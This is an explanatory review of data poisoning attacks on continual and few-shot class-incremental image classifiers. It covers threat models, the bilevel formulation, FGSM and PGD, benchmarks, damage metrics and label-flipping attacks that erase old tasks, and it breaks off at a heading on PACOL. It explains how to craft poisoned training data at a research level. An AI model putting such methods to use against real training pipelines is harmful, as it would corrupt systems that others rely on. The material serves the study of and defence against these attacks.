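# Data poisoning in continual and few-shot learning: threat models, benchmarks and differences from static classifiers

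## Poisoning, continual learning and few-shot learning: the background

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wants. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a set of classes. Most classifiers are now neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, or numerical weights, until its outputs agree with the labels on a large set of examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can influence the weights.

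Most research on poisoning concerns static classifiers, which their owners train once on all the data together (joint training) and do not update afterwards. But many deployed systems keep learning. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive language from the people who talked to it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives another example in its classification of attacks on machine learning. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their intrusion detectors on recent sensor data, because the normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while operators are collecting this data can make the detector miss the real attack later.

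Continual learning updates a model repeatedly, each time on new data, which gives an attacker many chances to insert poisoned data. Few-shot learning builds a classifier from a handful of labelled examples, sometimes only one per class, so each altered example has a large effect. This does not prove that such learners are easier to poison, since later clean updates may also remove the poison's effect.

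### Aims, labels, and the difference from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. NIST classifies this as an evasion attack. The model's weights stay the same, and the attacker has to change every input they want misclassified. Poisoning happens earlier and changes the weights, so the attacker usually doesn't need to change anything at test time. *MetaPoison* (2020), a paper on poisoning neural networks, stresses this difference. The two attacks are easy to confuse because the same gradient methods often produce both adversarial test images and poisoned training images.

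Cinà and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack (also called an availability attack) is meant to raise the error on clean test data in general, until the model is useless. A targeted attack is meant to make the model misclassify particular test examples without affecting the rest. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a chosen pattern, the trigger, to some training examples and links it to a chosen class. The model then behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. In their example, a street-sign classifier reads stop signs correctly unless one carries the trigger, in which case it outputs "speed limit". Unlike the other two, a backdoor attack also requires the attacker to place the trigger in the test input.

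Some of these aims are much easier to detect than others. An owner who monitors accuracy will usually notice an indiscriminate attack, as NIST points out, while targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. The crudest attack, label flipping, changes only the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the inputs and every label stays correct. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anybody can submit a file to a shared platform but antivirus software assigns the label. Some authors also require the change to be too small for a person to see, but usage varies. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, call their attack clean-label although it includes image corruptions, such as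 heavy blur, that anyone would notice.

### The bilevel problem

The standard formal statement of poisoning, for a static classifier, has one optimisation problem inside another. Let $D$ be the clean training data and $D_p(\delta)$ the examples under the attacker's control after the attacker has added the perturbations $\delta$. Let $\Delta$ be the set of perturbations that the attacker's limits allow, and $V$ a clean validation set that stands in for the test data. In the indiscriminate case the attacker solves

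$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; L\big(V,\theta^*(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(D\cup D_p(\delta),\,\theta\big).$$

The attacker's outer problem is to choose data that maximise the trained model's loss on clean examples. The inner problem belongs to the victim (whoever trains the model), who finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the loss on the chosen data. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss on a target image $x_t$ paired with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), a paper on defences, formulates the clean-label version with a cap $\xi$ on the change to any pixel and no perturbation to examples outside the attacker's control.

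To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how the final loss responds to a small change in $\delta$. The loss depends on $\delta$ only through the trained weights, and differentiating the condition that $\theta^*$ is a minimum gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\delta}=-\,\nabla_\theta L(V,\theta^*)^{\top}\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\delta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}.$$

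Read from the right, the last factor is the change in the training gradient when the poison changes a little, the inverse matrix turns that into a shift of the minimum, and the first factor turns the shift into a change of validation loss. (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, print the formula without the minus sign that this derivation produces.)

This is workable for older and simpler models. The early attacks relied on an inner problem with an exact solution, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). Several parts of the scheme fail for deep networks. The matrix of second derivatives has one row and one column per weight, so even a modest network with a million weights needs a matrix with $10^{12}$ entries. The training loss has many minima, and different random starts lead to different weights, so the trained model $\theta^*(\delta)$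 is not well defined. Training also tends to stop before it reaches any minimum. Taken literally, the procedure also requires the attacker to retrain the victim's model after every adjustment of the poison. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) calls the full problem intractable.

Attackers therefore solve something easier:

- Back-gradient methods compute the gradient for the poison while the poisoned model is still learning, and so avoid solving the inner problem to the end. *MetaPoison* belongs to this line, and Cinà and colleagues report that it optimises the poison against a whole set of networks with different starting weights and training lengths, so that the result depends less on any one of them.
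- Gradient alignment drops the inner problem. The attacker chooses poison whose training gradient points the same way as the gradient that would make the model misclassify the target, so ordinary training on the poison pushes the weights where the attacker wants them.
- Feature collision ignores training almost entirely. With $\phi$ for the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, the attacker minimises $\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(z)\rVert^2$, so that a harmless-looking training image $x+\delta$ lands on top of the target $z$ in feature space. A classifier that learns the label of one will tend to give it to the other.

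Feature collision depends on the feature extractor $\phi$ staying fixed while the victim trains the last layer. Zhao and colleagues note that the effect gradually wears off if the victim then retrains the whole network on new clean data. A continual learner that keeps changing its feature extractor routinely does something similar.

In 2022, Cinà and colleagues considered it still unclear how much indiscriminate poisoning could harm deep networks. The clean-label attacks that worked on these networks had to alter a large fraction of the training set, and the researchers doubted that an attacker could often get access to that much of it. Their doubt is reasonable for a large static dataset, but less so when the data arrive in small batches.

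### Learning from a sequence of tasks

In continual learning, the data arrive as a sequence of tasks $D_1, D_2, \ldots, D_T$, and the learner starts each update from the weights the previous update produced. By then, most of the old data are no longer available because of storage, privacy or cost, but the model should still do well on all tasks so far.

Researchers distinguish three continual learning settings by what information the model receives and what it has to output. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains the difference using a set of handwritten digits split into five tasks, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. In task-incremental learning, each test image comes with its task number, so the model only has to choose between two digits, such as 0 and 1. In class-incremental learning, the task number is missing and the model has to choose among all ten digits.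 In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the kind of data changes, as when the model has to classify the digits in each of the five tasks as even or odd. Class-incremental learning is the hardest of the three because the model has to distinguish between classes that never appeared together in training. Findings about accuracy or attacks in the task-incremental setting do not automatically carry over to it.

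A network that trains on each task in turn suffers catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of accuracy on earlier tasks. The same weights serve old and new classes, and nothing in the loss on the new data prevents training from overwriting weights that the old classes depend on. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, describe this as a conflict of gradients, in which the update for the new task points against those for the old tasks. Freezing the weights would prevent forgetting, but the network could then learn nothing new. Every continual-learning method therefore compromises between stability, which is how well a learner keeps old knowledge, and plasticity, which is how well it takes in new knowledge.

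The remedies fall into three families. Replay mixes old examples, either stored or generated, into the training on the new task; the stored ones are called exemplars. The second family adds parameters. For example, the dynamically expandable representation (DER), one of the learners that Kluss and Bunzel attack, adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the earlier ones. The third family, regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss to keep the model close to its previous state. In practice, methods often combine these families.

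The best-known penalty is that of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from 2017. After one old task, training on task $t$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_t(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*}\big)^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss on the new data, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ measures how much the old task depends on weight $i$. It is an entry of the Fisher information, computed by averaging, over examples of the old task, the squared derivative of the log-probability of the label with respect to that weight. Moving a weight away from $\theta_i^*$ increases the penalty a lot if $F_i$ is large and very little if it is near zero. Both $\theta^*$ and $F$ come from the old task's data, so if those data were poisoned, EWC preserves the poisoned weights, using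 importances that the poison has also distorted.

Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of squared penalty but measures a weight's importance by how much changes to that weight reduced the loss during training on the old task. Learning without forgetting (LwF) records the old model's outputs on the new task's inputs before the update, then penalises the new model for departing from them. None of these three methods stores old data.

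Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, fold the family into one formula, which their proofs then use:

$$w_t\in\arg\min_{w}\;\Big\{\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{z\in D_t}\ell(w,z)+\frac12\,\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert^2_{H_t}\Big\}.$$

The first term is the average loss over the $n_t$ examples of task $t$. The second is a squared distance from the previous weights $w_{t-1}$, where the matrix $H_t$ determines how strongly changes in each direction are penalised. If $H_t$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda F_i$, the second term is EWC's penalty. They write that any regularisation-based strategy fits this form, which seems a little too broad. LwF penalises changes in outputs, which is approximately a squared distance between weights only while the new weights are close to the old.

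### Learning from a handful of examples

Few-shot problems have a standard format. In an $N$-way $K$-shot problem there are $N$ classes with $K$ labelled examples each, often five classes with one or five examples. The labelled examples form the support set and the unlabelled ones to classify form the query set. Training a whole network on five or twenty-five images is hopeless, so the usual approach takes a feature extractor $\phi$ that somebody has already trained on other, more plentiful classes. For each new class $c$ the classifier computes a prototype, the mean feature vector of the class's support examples,

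$$p_c=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(x_i),$$

and gives a query image the class whose prototype is nearest.

The effect of scarcity is easy to calculate for a prototype. If an attacker replaces one of a class's $K$ support images, $x$, with $x'$, the prototype moves by $\big(\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)/K$. With five images in the class, that is a fifth of the distance the image moves in feature space; with five hundred, it is one five-hundredth. Because the classifier is computed by averaging rather than training, the inner problem of the bilevel formulation also has an exact solution, and the attacker can differentiate through it. This appears to be a large advantage, but its practical value is less certain because the attacker may have only a few examples, which are a poor guide to the images the classifier will later receive.

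Few-shot class-incremental learning (FSCIL) combines continual learning and few-shot learning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the format in their survey *Few-shot Class-incremental Learning for Classification and Object Detection*. Training is divided into sessions, or tasks, and no two sessions share a class. The first, the base session, has plenty of labelled data, and the later ones follow the $N$-way $K$-shot format. After each session, the model is tested on images from all the classes so far, without being told which session they came from.

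Zhang and colleagues name two core difficulties: the tension between stability and plasticity, and the fact that the average loss on a few training examples is an unreliable estimate of the loss on new ones. A model can therefore fit five training images perfectly and still misclassify a sixth. Such errors can also carry over from one session to the next. Many FSCIL methods respond by training the feature extractor in the base session and then freezing it, so that later sessions only add prototypes or a few classifier weights. If an attacker can alter only the later sessions, the poison cannot change the frozen features, but it can still misplace the new prototypes. A misplaced prototype may also cause the model to assign images of old classes to the new class.

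### FGSM and PGD

Two methods for perturbing an image come up again and again in this literature, and both began as ways of making adversarial examples. Training a network requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The same computation, carried one step further back, gives the derivative with respect to each pixel of the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along it:

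$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Each pixel's value changes by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss for the true label $y$. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel could raise it more.

The loss is not linear, and so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

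$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the permitted region, so that no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. To steer the image towards a chosen wrong class, the attacker replaces $y$ with that class and subtracts the gradient term. Kluss and Bunzel use a variant that divides the gradient by its length and limits the overall (Euclidean) distance from the original.

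FGSM and PGD both hold the weights $\theta$ fixed and find images that an existing model misclassifies. Those images do not necessarily do damage when a model trains on them. An attacker who puts PGD images into a training set, instead of solving the bilevel problem, assumes that they will. They can, but the formula does not ensure it.

### The questions that define a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For a static classifier it can be short. A learner that updates needs a longer one, and the bilevel problem shows why. Write $\theta_t=A(\theta_{t-1},D_t)$ for one update, where $A$ is the learning algorithm, and suppose the attacker alters the data of task $p$ and scores the model after task $T$. The attacker's objective is then a sum

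$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\sum_{s} c_s\,L(V_s,\theta_T),$$

in which $V_s$ is a clean validation set for task $s$. The weight $c_s$ is positive for the tasks that the attacker wants to spoil, zero for those of no interest, and negative for those that should stay accurate so that nobody gets suspicious. If $T=p$, only one update lies between the poison and the score. If $T$ is later, the effect of the poison passes through every update in between, and an exact gradient would call for data that may not exist yet.

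Published attacks rest on very different assumptions. Pawlak and colleagues tabulate six attacks that preceded their own. All six addressed task-incremental learning, and none addressed class-incremental learning. Four assumed the attacker had access to more than one task, and a slightly different set of four assumed access to the model during training. Comparing two attacks requires answering six questions first.

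1. Which tasks can the attacker alter? It may be a single one, several, or a steady share of the whole sequence. Hu and Duan call an attack frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, and infrequent if it stays below some fixed number however long the sequence runs.

2. Which other data can the attacker see? Data from past tasks may be gone for everyone. Hu and Duan point out that in their setting neither attacker nor defender can compute the loss over all earlier tasks, because both see only the current dataset. Sight of future data sounds like a stronger assumption. Kluss and Bunzel defend it on the ground that a model has a known purpose, so somebody may already have collected the data for a later update.

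3. Can the attacker see the model? A white-box attacker knows its weights and a black-box attacker does not, with various grey areas in between; a common way round is to build the poison on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. With an updating learner there is the further question of when. The weights before an update are not the weights after it, and an attacker who aims at a later task has to train a copy forward on a guess at what is coming.

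4. What is the budget? It has two parts, how many examples the attacker may change and how much each may change. The first needs a denominator. In one experiment of Pawlak and colleagues a typical task holds ten of the hundred classes in the dataset, so that poisoning all of it means 100 per cent of one update and only 10 per cent of the data as a whole. They argue that a single supplier could plausibly manage that, while most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the data is bad. The second part has its own trap. Hu and Duan call an attack bounded if its allowed size grows more slowly than the number of tasks, which has nothing to do with whether a person could see the change.

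5. What is the aim: general damage, particular mistakes, or a backdoor? For a backdoor in an updating learner it also matters how many later updates it has to survive.

6. Which tasks suffer? Harm to past tasks is forced forgetting, an attack on stability. Harm to the present task is what poisoning a static classifier does. Harm to future tasks is an attack on plasticity: the poisoned update leaves the model in a state from which it learns the next classes badly, although the data for those classes are clean. An owner who checks accuracy after each update could miss this kind of damage at first, because the classes it affects are not yet in the test set.

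## The benchmarks and how damage is measured

Two attacks can be compared fairly only if they use the same data, split into tasks in the same way and scored by the same measure. Researchers who study poisoning in learners that update mostly borrow all three from research on accuracy. Pawlak and colleagues, Kluss and Bunzel, and others use datasets and splits designed to test learning on clean data, and set their own poison budgets.

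### Datasets and splits

The simplest dataset is MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. Split-MNIST divides the ten digits among several tasks, usually two to a task. Rotation-MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task and rotates the images by a different angle in each, so it tests domain-incremental learning. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Split-SVHN divides their digits among tasks. CIFAR-10 has colour images, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of images, each 64 pixels square. Pawlak and colleagues use it to check that their attacks also work on larger images.

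Studies that use the same benchmark can divide it into tasks differently. Pawlak and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes, while Kluss and Bunzel split it into ten tasks of one class. The ten-task split is harder because a network that sees only one class at a time can reach a low loss by predicting that class for every input. For CIFAR-100, Pawlak and colleagues put 50 classes in the first task and ten in each of the five later tasks.

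The name of the setting can also be ambiguous. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) attacked learners on Rotation-MNIST, Split-MNIST, Split-SVHN and Split-CIFAR-10. They call their harder setting task-incremental but also write that the model can predict the original class without a task number, which sounds like class-incremental learning. Pawlak and colleagues list the work as task-incremental.

FSCIL has three standard datasets. The splits below are those that Zhang and colleagues give in their survey.

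| Dataset | Content | Base classes | Later sessions | Format of a later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, 84 pixels square | 60 | 8 | 5-way 5-shot |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes, 32 pixels square | 60 | 8 | 5-way 5-shot |
| CUB-200 | 200 species of bird, 224 pixels square | 100 | 10 | 10-way 10-shot |

The last entry is doubtful. *A New Benchmark for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses five images per class on all three datasets. Both papers credit their splits to Tao and colleagues, who introduced FSCIL in 2020, so one of them is presumably mistaken. The number of images per class changes the poisoning rate, since one altered image is 2% of a five-shot CUB-200 session but 1% of a ten-shot one.

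*Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (Kang, Wu and Wang, 2025) tests its attacks on these three datasets. The paper describes its test bed as a recognised FSCIL benchmark that supports poisoning during training, but the datasets are those normally used to measure accuracy.

### Shared software

Pawlak and colleagues take their learners from FACIL, a framework for class-incremental learning that Masana and colleagues published alongside a survey in 2022. Kluss and Bunzel combine two open-source libraries, Avalanche for continual learning and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for attacks, including PGD. Avalanche splits the datasets, trains the learners, computes accuracy and forgetting, and logs the results. The toolbox receives a copy of the current model and returns perturbed images, and Avalanche then trains the real model on them.

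Avalanche is designed for unpoisoned data. Its automatic sorting and checking of labels interfered with an attack that gives one task the label of another, and Kluss and Bunzel needed several attempts to work around this. They also could not start the attack at the first task with Avalanche's version of iCaRL, a learner with replay, because it needs exemplars from an earlier task.

### The benchmark for static classifiers

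Results for static classifiers were also hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-ran four well-known attacks, two targeted and two backdoor. In settings close to those of the original papers, the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. The researchers then changed one element of the set-up at a time. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a routine step in practice, reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%. The rate for convex polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space, fell from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%.

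Some of the earlier results were also very noisy. The original paper on one of the backdoors reported ten trials on CIFAR-10. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the standard error over ten trials is about 16 percentage points.

The benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues built fixes these choices. No pixel may change by more than 8 steps out of 255, every attack faces the same random draw of targets, and most results are averages over 100 trials. There are two ways of training the victim:

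- In the transfer test, the victim freezes a feature extractor trained on clean CIFAR-100 images and trains only a last layer on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, of which 25 are poisoned.
- In the other test, the victim trains a whole network from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images.

When models were trained from scratch, five of the six attacks in the final comparison succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the sixth, a gradient-alignment attack called Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time. In the transfer test, the best attack succeeded 85% of the time against a feature extractor that the attacker knew and 8.5% of the time against extractors that the attacker did not know. The transfer test is closer to FSCIL with frozen features, although it has 250 images per class and FSCIL has five.

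The benchmark dates from 2020 and covers one round of training. Its score is the share of trials in which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, so it cannot measure forgetting or failure to learn a later task. The studies above of learners that keep updating have not settled on a common test. They differ in budget, learner and what counts as a small change. Liu and Ditzler cap the change to each pixel, Kluss and Bunzel cap the overall Euclidean distance, and Pawlak and colleagues use five preset levels of corruption.

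### What the budget is a percentage of

Suppose an attacker corrupts every training image in five of the ten classes of one CIFAR-100 task. Those 2,500 images are 50% of the task's 5,000 images and 5% of the full training set of 50,000. If this is the fourth task in the split that Pawlak and colleagues use, the learner has received 40,000 images by the end of that task, and 6.25% of them are corrupt. All three percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them could think the attack is massive or slight.

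The table applies the first two denominators to several cases. For the static benchmark they coincide, since there is only one training set.

| Case | Images altered | Share of the task | Share of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawlak and colleagues, half the classes of a CIFAR-100 task | 2,500 | 50% | 5% |
| Kluss and Bunzel, gradient attacks on a CIFAR-10 task | about 2,150 to 2,400 | 43–48% | 4.3–4.8% |
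| Kluss and Bunzel, exchange of all labels or images in a CIFAR-10 task | 5,000 | 100% | 10% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, transfer test | 25 | 1% | 1% |
| One image in a CIFAR-100 session in FSCIL | 1 | 4% | 0.003% |

In the FSCIL row, the base session has 30,000 images and the eight later sessions have 200 in total. An attacker who controlled 100% of the data in each later session would control less than 0.7% of all the training data.

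For some attacks, the share of each class that is corrupted matters more than either figure. Pawlak and colleagues found that corrupting 4% of CIFAR-100 did much less damage than corrupting 5%. In their design, corrupting 4% of the dataset means corrupting 80% of the images in the affected classes, which leaves the learner 100 clean examples of each, while corrupting 5% means corrupting every image in those classes.

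Whether the attacker replaces images or adds them also matters. Liu and Ditzler's example budget is 1% of the current task, which would be 100 images in a two-class CIFAR-10 task. Their label-flipping attack adds mislabelled images from an old task to a new one, so the attacker needs old data as well as access to the new task. The percentage does not reflect this requirement.

The percentage of poisoned data is an incomplete measure even when everyone agrees on the denominator. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set. Success rates changed with no consistent trend, and whether feature collision or convex polytope looked stronger depended on the size of the dataset. A study of updating learners should therefore report the number of altered images and the size of the task as well as the percentage.

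### Accuracy, forgetting and damage

Let $a_{k,i}$ be the accuracy on clean test images of task $i$ after the learner has trained on task $k$, and let $T$ be the last task. Three quantities do most of the work:

$$A_T=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{T,i},\qquad F_i=a_{i,i}-a_{T,i},\qquad \Delta_i=a^{\text{clean}}_{T,i}-a^{\text{pois}}_{T,i}.$$

$A_T$ is the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. $F_i$ is the forgetting of task $i$, the accuracy just after the model learned it minus the accuracy at the end. $\Delta_i$ is the accuracy lost to the attack, and measuring it requires two complete runs, one on clean data and one on poisoned data.

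An attack's damage is the forgetting it causes beyond what would happen without poison. For example, a model might learn a task to 90% accuracy, then fall to 70% on it while learning later, clean tasks. If one of those later tasks is poisoned, accuracy falls to 50% instead. The poisoned run loses 40 points, but 20 of them would have been lost without poison, so the attack caused the other 20. A study that reported only the fall from 90% to 50% would report twice the damage the attack caused.

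In this example the damage equals the extra forgetting, because the model had learned the task before the poison arrived. If the poison comes earlier, or in the task itself, the first accuracy changes too. Substituting the definition of $F_i$ into $\Delta_i$ gives

$$\Delta_i=\big(a^{\text{clean}}_{i,i}-a^{\text{pois}}_{i,i}\big)+\big(F^{\text{pois}}_i-F^{\text{clean}}_i\big).$$

The first bracket is the harm to learning the task, and the second is the harm to remembering it. Suppose poison limits the model to 30% accuracy on the task, and accuracy stays there. Forgetting is then zero, compared with 20 points in the clean run, even though the attack has lowered accuracy by 40 points. Low forgetting can therefore mean that the model learned little. Kluss and Bunzel report negative average forgetting under one of their attacks and suggest that the attack can mitigate forgetting, but it also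 sharply reduced accuracy on the poisoned classes.

Accuracy in the clean run also limits how much accuracy an attack can remove. EWC ends Pawlak and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sequence with an average accuracy of 18.2% on clean data, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%. A small loss there is therefore weak evidence that EWC is robust.

The measured damage also depends on when accuracy is tested. According to Pawlak and colleagues, most work on continual learning reports accuracy right after the poisoned task. They also report it at the end of the task sequence, which is the only way to see whether the poison harms later tasks or the learner recovers. Training is random, so comparing one poisoned run with one clean run can mislead. Kluss and Bunzel average over ten of each for every combination of attack, learner and tasks.

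The owner of a real system usually cannot compute these quantities, because the old tasks' data are gone. Damage to an old task can therefore go unnoticed during training, as *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022) points out.

"Average accuracy" has a second meaning in FSCIL. Let $\mathrm{Acc}_b$ be the accuracy on all classes seen up to session $b$, where session 0 is the base session and $B$ is the last. Zhang and colleagues define average accuracy as the mean of $\mathrm{Acc}_0,\dots,\mathrm{Acc}_B$, which averages over time rather than over tasks. Their other measure, performance drop, is $\mathrm{Acc}_0-\mathrm{Acc}_B$. (They print $\mathrm{Acc}_B-\mathrm{Acc}_0$, but they also say that lower values are better, which fits the order used here.) Performance drop does not measure forgetting alone, because accuracy also falls when there are more classes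 to choose from and when the new classes are hard to learn.

These measures are easy to mix up, as the main table in Kang and colleagues' paper shows. The paper properly defines damage as clean accuracy minus poisoned accuracy. The table's caption describes one column as the loss in the last session, but for FGSM that column gives the difference between the clean and poisoned averages over all sessions. For the paper's own attack, it gives 58.89 points, which is the accuracy in the base session, before any poisoning, minus the poisoned average. Calculated as for FGSM, the figure would be 45.65 points.

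### The static reference in few-shot class-incremental learning

To find out how much of the damage comes from learning in sequence, a researcher can put the same poison into the training data of a static classifier and subtract:

$$E=\big(a^{\text{clean}}_{\text{seq}}-a^{\text{pois}}_{\text{seq}}\big)-\big(a^{\text{clean}}_{\text{joint}}-a^{\text{pois}}_{\text{joint}}\big).$$

Pawlak and colleagues make this comparison for ordinary class-incremental learning, where joint training normally gives the best accuracy. In few-shot class-incremental learning (FSCIL), joint training can fail badly. On CIFAR-100, each base class has 500 training images and each new class has five. A network trained on all the classes together can fail to learn the new ones almost entirely, because they contribute less than 1% of the loss.

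Kim and colleagues found that, on clean data, standard joint training classified 78.8% of the base-class images correctly after the last session, but only 1.9% of the new-class images. For the new classes, the second bracket in the formula can therefore hardly exceed 1.9 points, whatever the poison does. The static classifier would look almost immune to an attack on new classes only because it had barely learned them. This is hard to see from the overall accuracy of 48.1%, which would fall by less than one point if the classifier got every new-class image wrong.

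The remedy combines three techniques from research on unbalanced data. The first blends images of rare and common classes to create extra training images, the second gives rare classes more weight in the loss, and the third changes the optimiser to help the model generalise on rare classes.

| Dataset | New classes, standard joint training | New classes, corrected | Base classes, standard | Base classes, corrected |
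|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.9% | 32.5% | 78.8% | 70.5% |
| miniImageNet | 2.1% | 29.1% | 72.3% | 66.7% |
| CUB-200 | 40.1% | 51.4% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The collapse does not occur on CUB-200. Each base class there has only about 30 training images, which is six times as many as each new class has, rather than a hundred times as many. This supports the explanation that imbalance causes the collapse, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

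Kim and colleagues call the corrected model an upper bound, but in their tests this is true only of overall accuracy, not of accuracy on each group of classes. One FSCIL method reaches 37.3% on the new classes of CIFAR-100, above the corrected model's 32.5%, though its network is more than eight times as large. For poisoning, the corrected model is better treated as a static classifier that is accurate enough on the new classes for an attack to noticeably reduce that accuracy.

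Kim and colleagues also found that published FSCIL accuracies are hard to compare even without an attacker. Five of the eight methods they examined had used test images to choose the best version of the model during base training, and base training ranged from 100 to 600 passes through the data. When they re-ran all eight methods under common rules on CIFAR-100, six changed rank. Accuracy under attack in one paper therefore cannot be compared with clean accuracy in another.

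Kim and colleagues make all their comparisons on clean data, and Kang and colleagues' main results don't include a jointly trained model for comparison. Neither study measures how much of the damage to an FSCIL learner would also occur in a well-balanced static classifier.

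## Erasing an old task through the data of a new one

The attacks in this section target a task that the model has already learned from clean data. The attacker alters the data of a later task so that training on it ruins the model's accuracy on the earlier one. The main examples date from 2022 to 2024. The crudest attack mixes old images into the new training data. More refined attacks use old images only to design the poison, and the last one uses no old data.

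### Old images with wrong labels

Against a continual learner, a label-flipping attacker can take images from an old task, give them random wrong labels and add them to the data of the new task. Let $X_s$ be the old images, $\tilde Y_s$ their wrong labels, $D_t$ the clean data of the new task and $\eta$ the learning rate. Without any protection against forgetting, one training step is then

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;D_t)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;X_s,\tilde Y_s).$$

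The middle term trains the model on the new task, and the last term trains it to give wrong answers on the old one. The attacker needs some old examples and a way to add them to the new data, but doesn't need to see the model or optimise anything.

Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, tested this on a sequence of three ten-class datasets of handwritten digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. They added mislabelled digits to the second and third tasks at a rate of 10%. Final accuracy on the digits fell from 66.7% to 4.8% with EWC, from 66.0% to 3.8% with SI, and from 69.4% to 2.6% with online EWC, which merges the importances from all old tasks into one running estimate. Accuracy on the two newer tasks hardly changed under EWC, so an owner who tested only those tasks would not have noticed the attack.

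Random guessing among the ten digits would give 10% accuracy, so these models did worse than chance. The poison pairs each digit with every label except the right one, and a model that fits it learns to avoid the right answer, so "forgetting" is a slightly misleading name for the result. Li and Ditzler also describe the effect of their poison as a false memory.

Liu and Ditzler used a smaller share of poisoned data in *PACOL*, their sequel to this work (the first author appears to be the same person under a different surname). They poisoned only the last two of five tasks and measured accuracy on the first. On Rotation-MNIST, with 1% mislabelled images, EWC's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 60.8%, a drop within the experiment's noise. It fell to 41.1% with 3% and to 33.0% with 5%.

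They also write that label flipping does significantly more damage in continual learning than in offline (joint) training. This is plausible, but neither paper reports an offline run. Both compare poisoned continual learners only with clean ones.

The image counts make the claim plausible. If each Rotation-MNIST task holds all 60,000 training images, then 5% of two tasks is 6,000 mislabelled images of the first task. A static classifier would also train on the 60,000 correctly labelled ones, ten for every mislabelled one. EWC keeps no old images, so by the fourth task the only first-task images it trains on are mislabelled.

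Rehearsing old examples does not necessarily protect the learner, however. Liu and Ditzler also attacked deep generative replay, in which a second network generates imitations of old images for the classifier to rehearse. They expected rehearsal to counteract the poison, but a 1% dose of mislabelled images lowered accuracy on the first Rotation-MNIST task from 93.3% to 49.6%, a much larger fall than for any of the three regularised learners at that dose. One possible reason is that the mislabelled images are real, like the test images, while the rehearsed ones are imitations. The poison may also have affected the generator, which trains on the same data. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the replay learner also used a convolutional network while the others used a simpler one.

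The large effects were on digit images, and the effect was far weaker on photographs. On Split-CIFAR-10, a 1% poisoning rate lowered first-task accuracy from 78.3% by less than two points, whether or not the attacker flipped labels.

### PACOL: the same push from correctly labelled images

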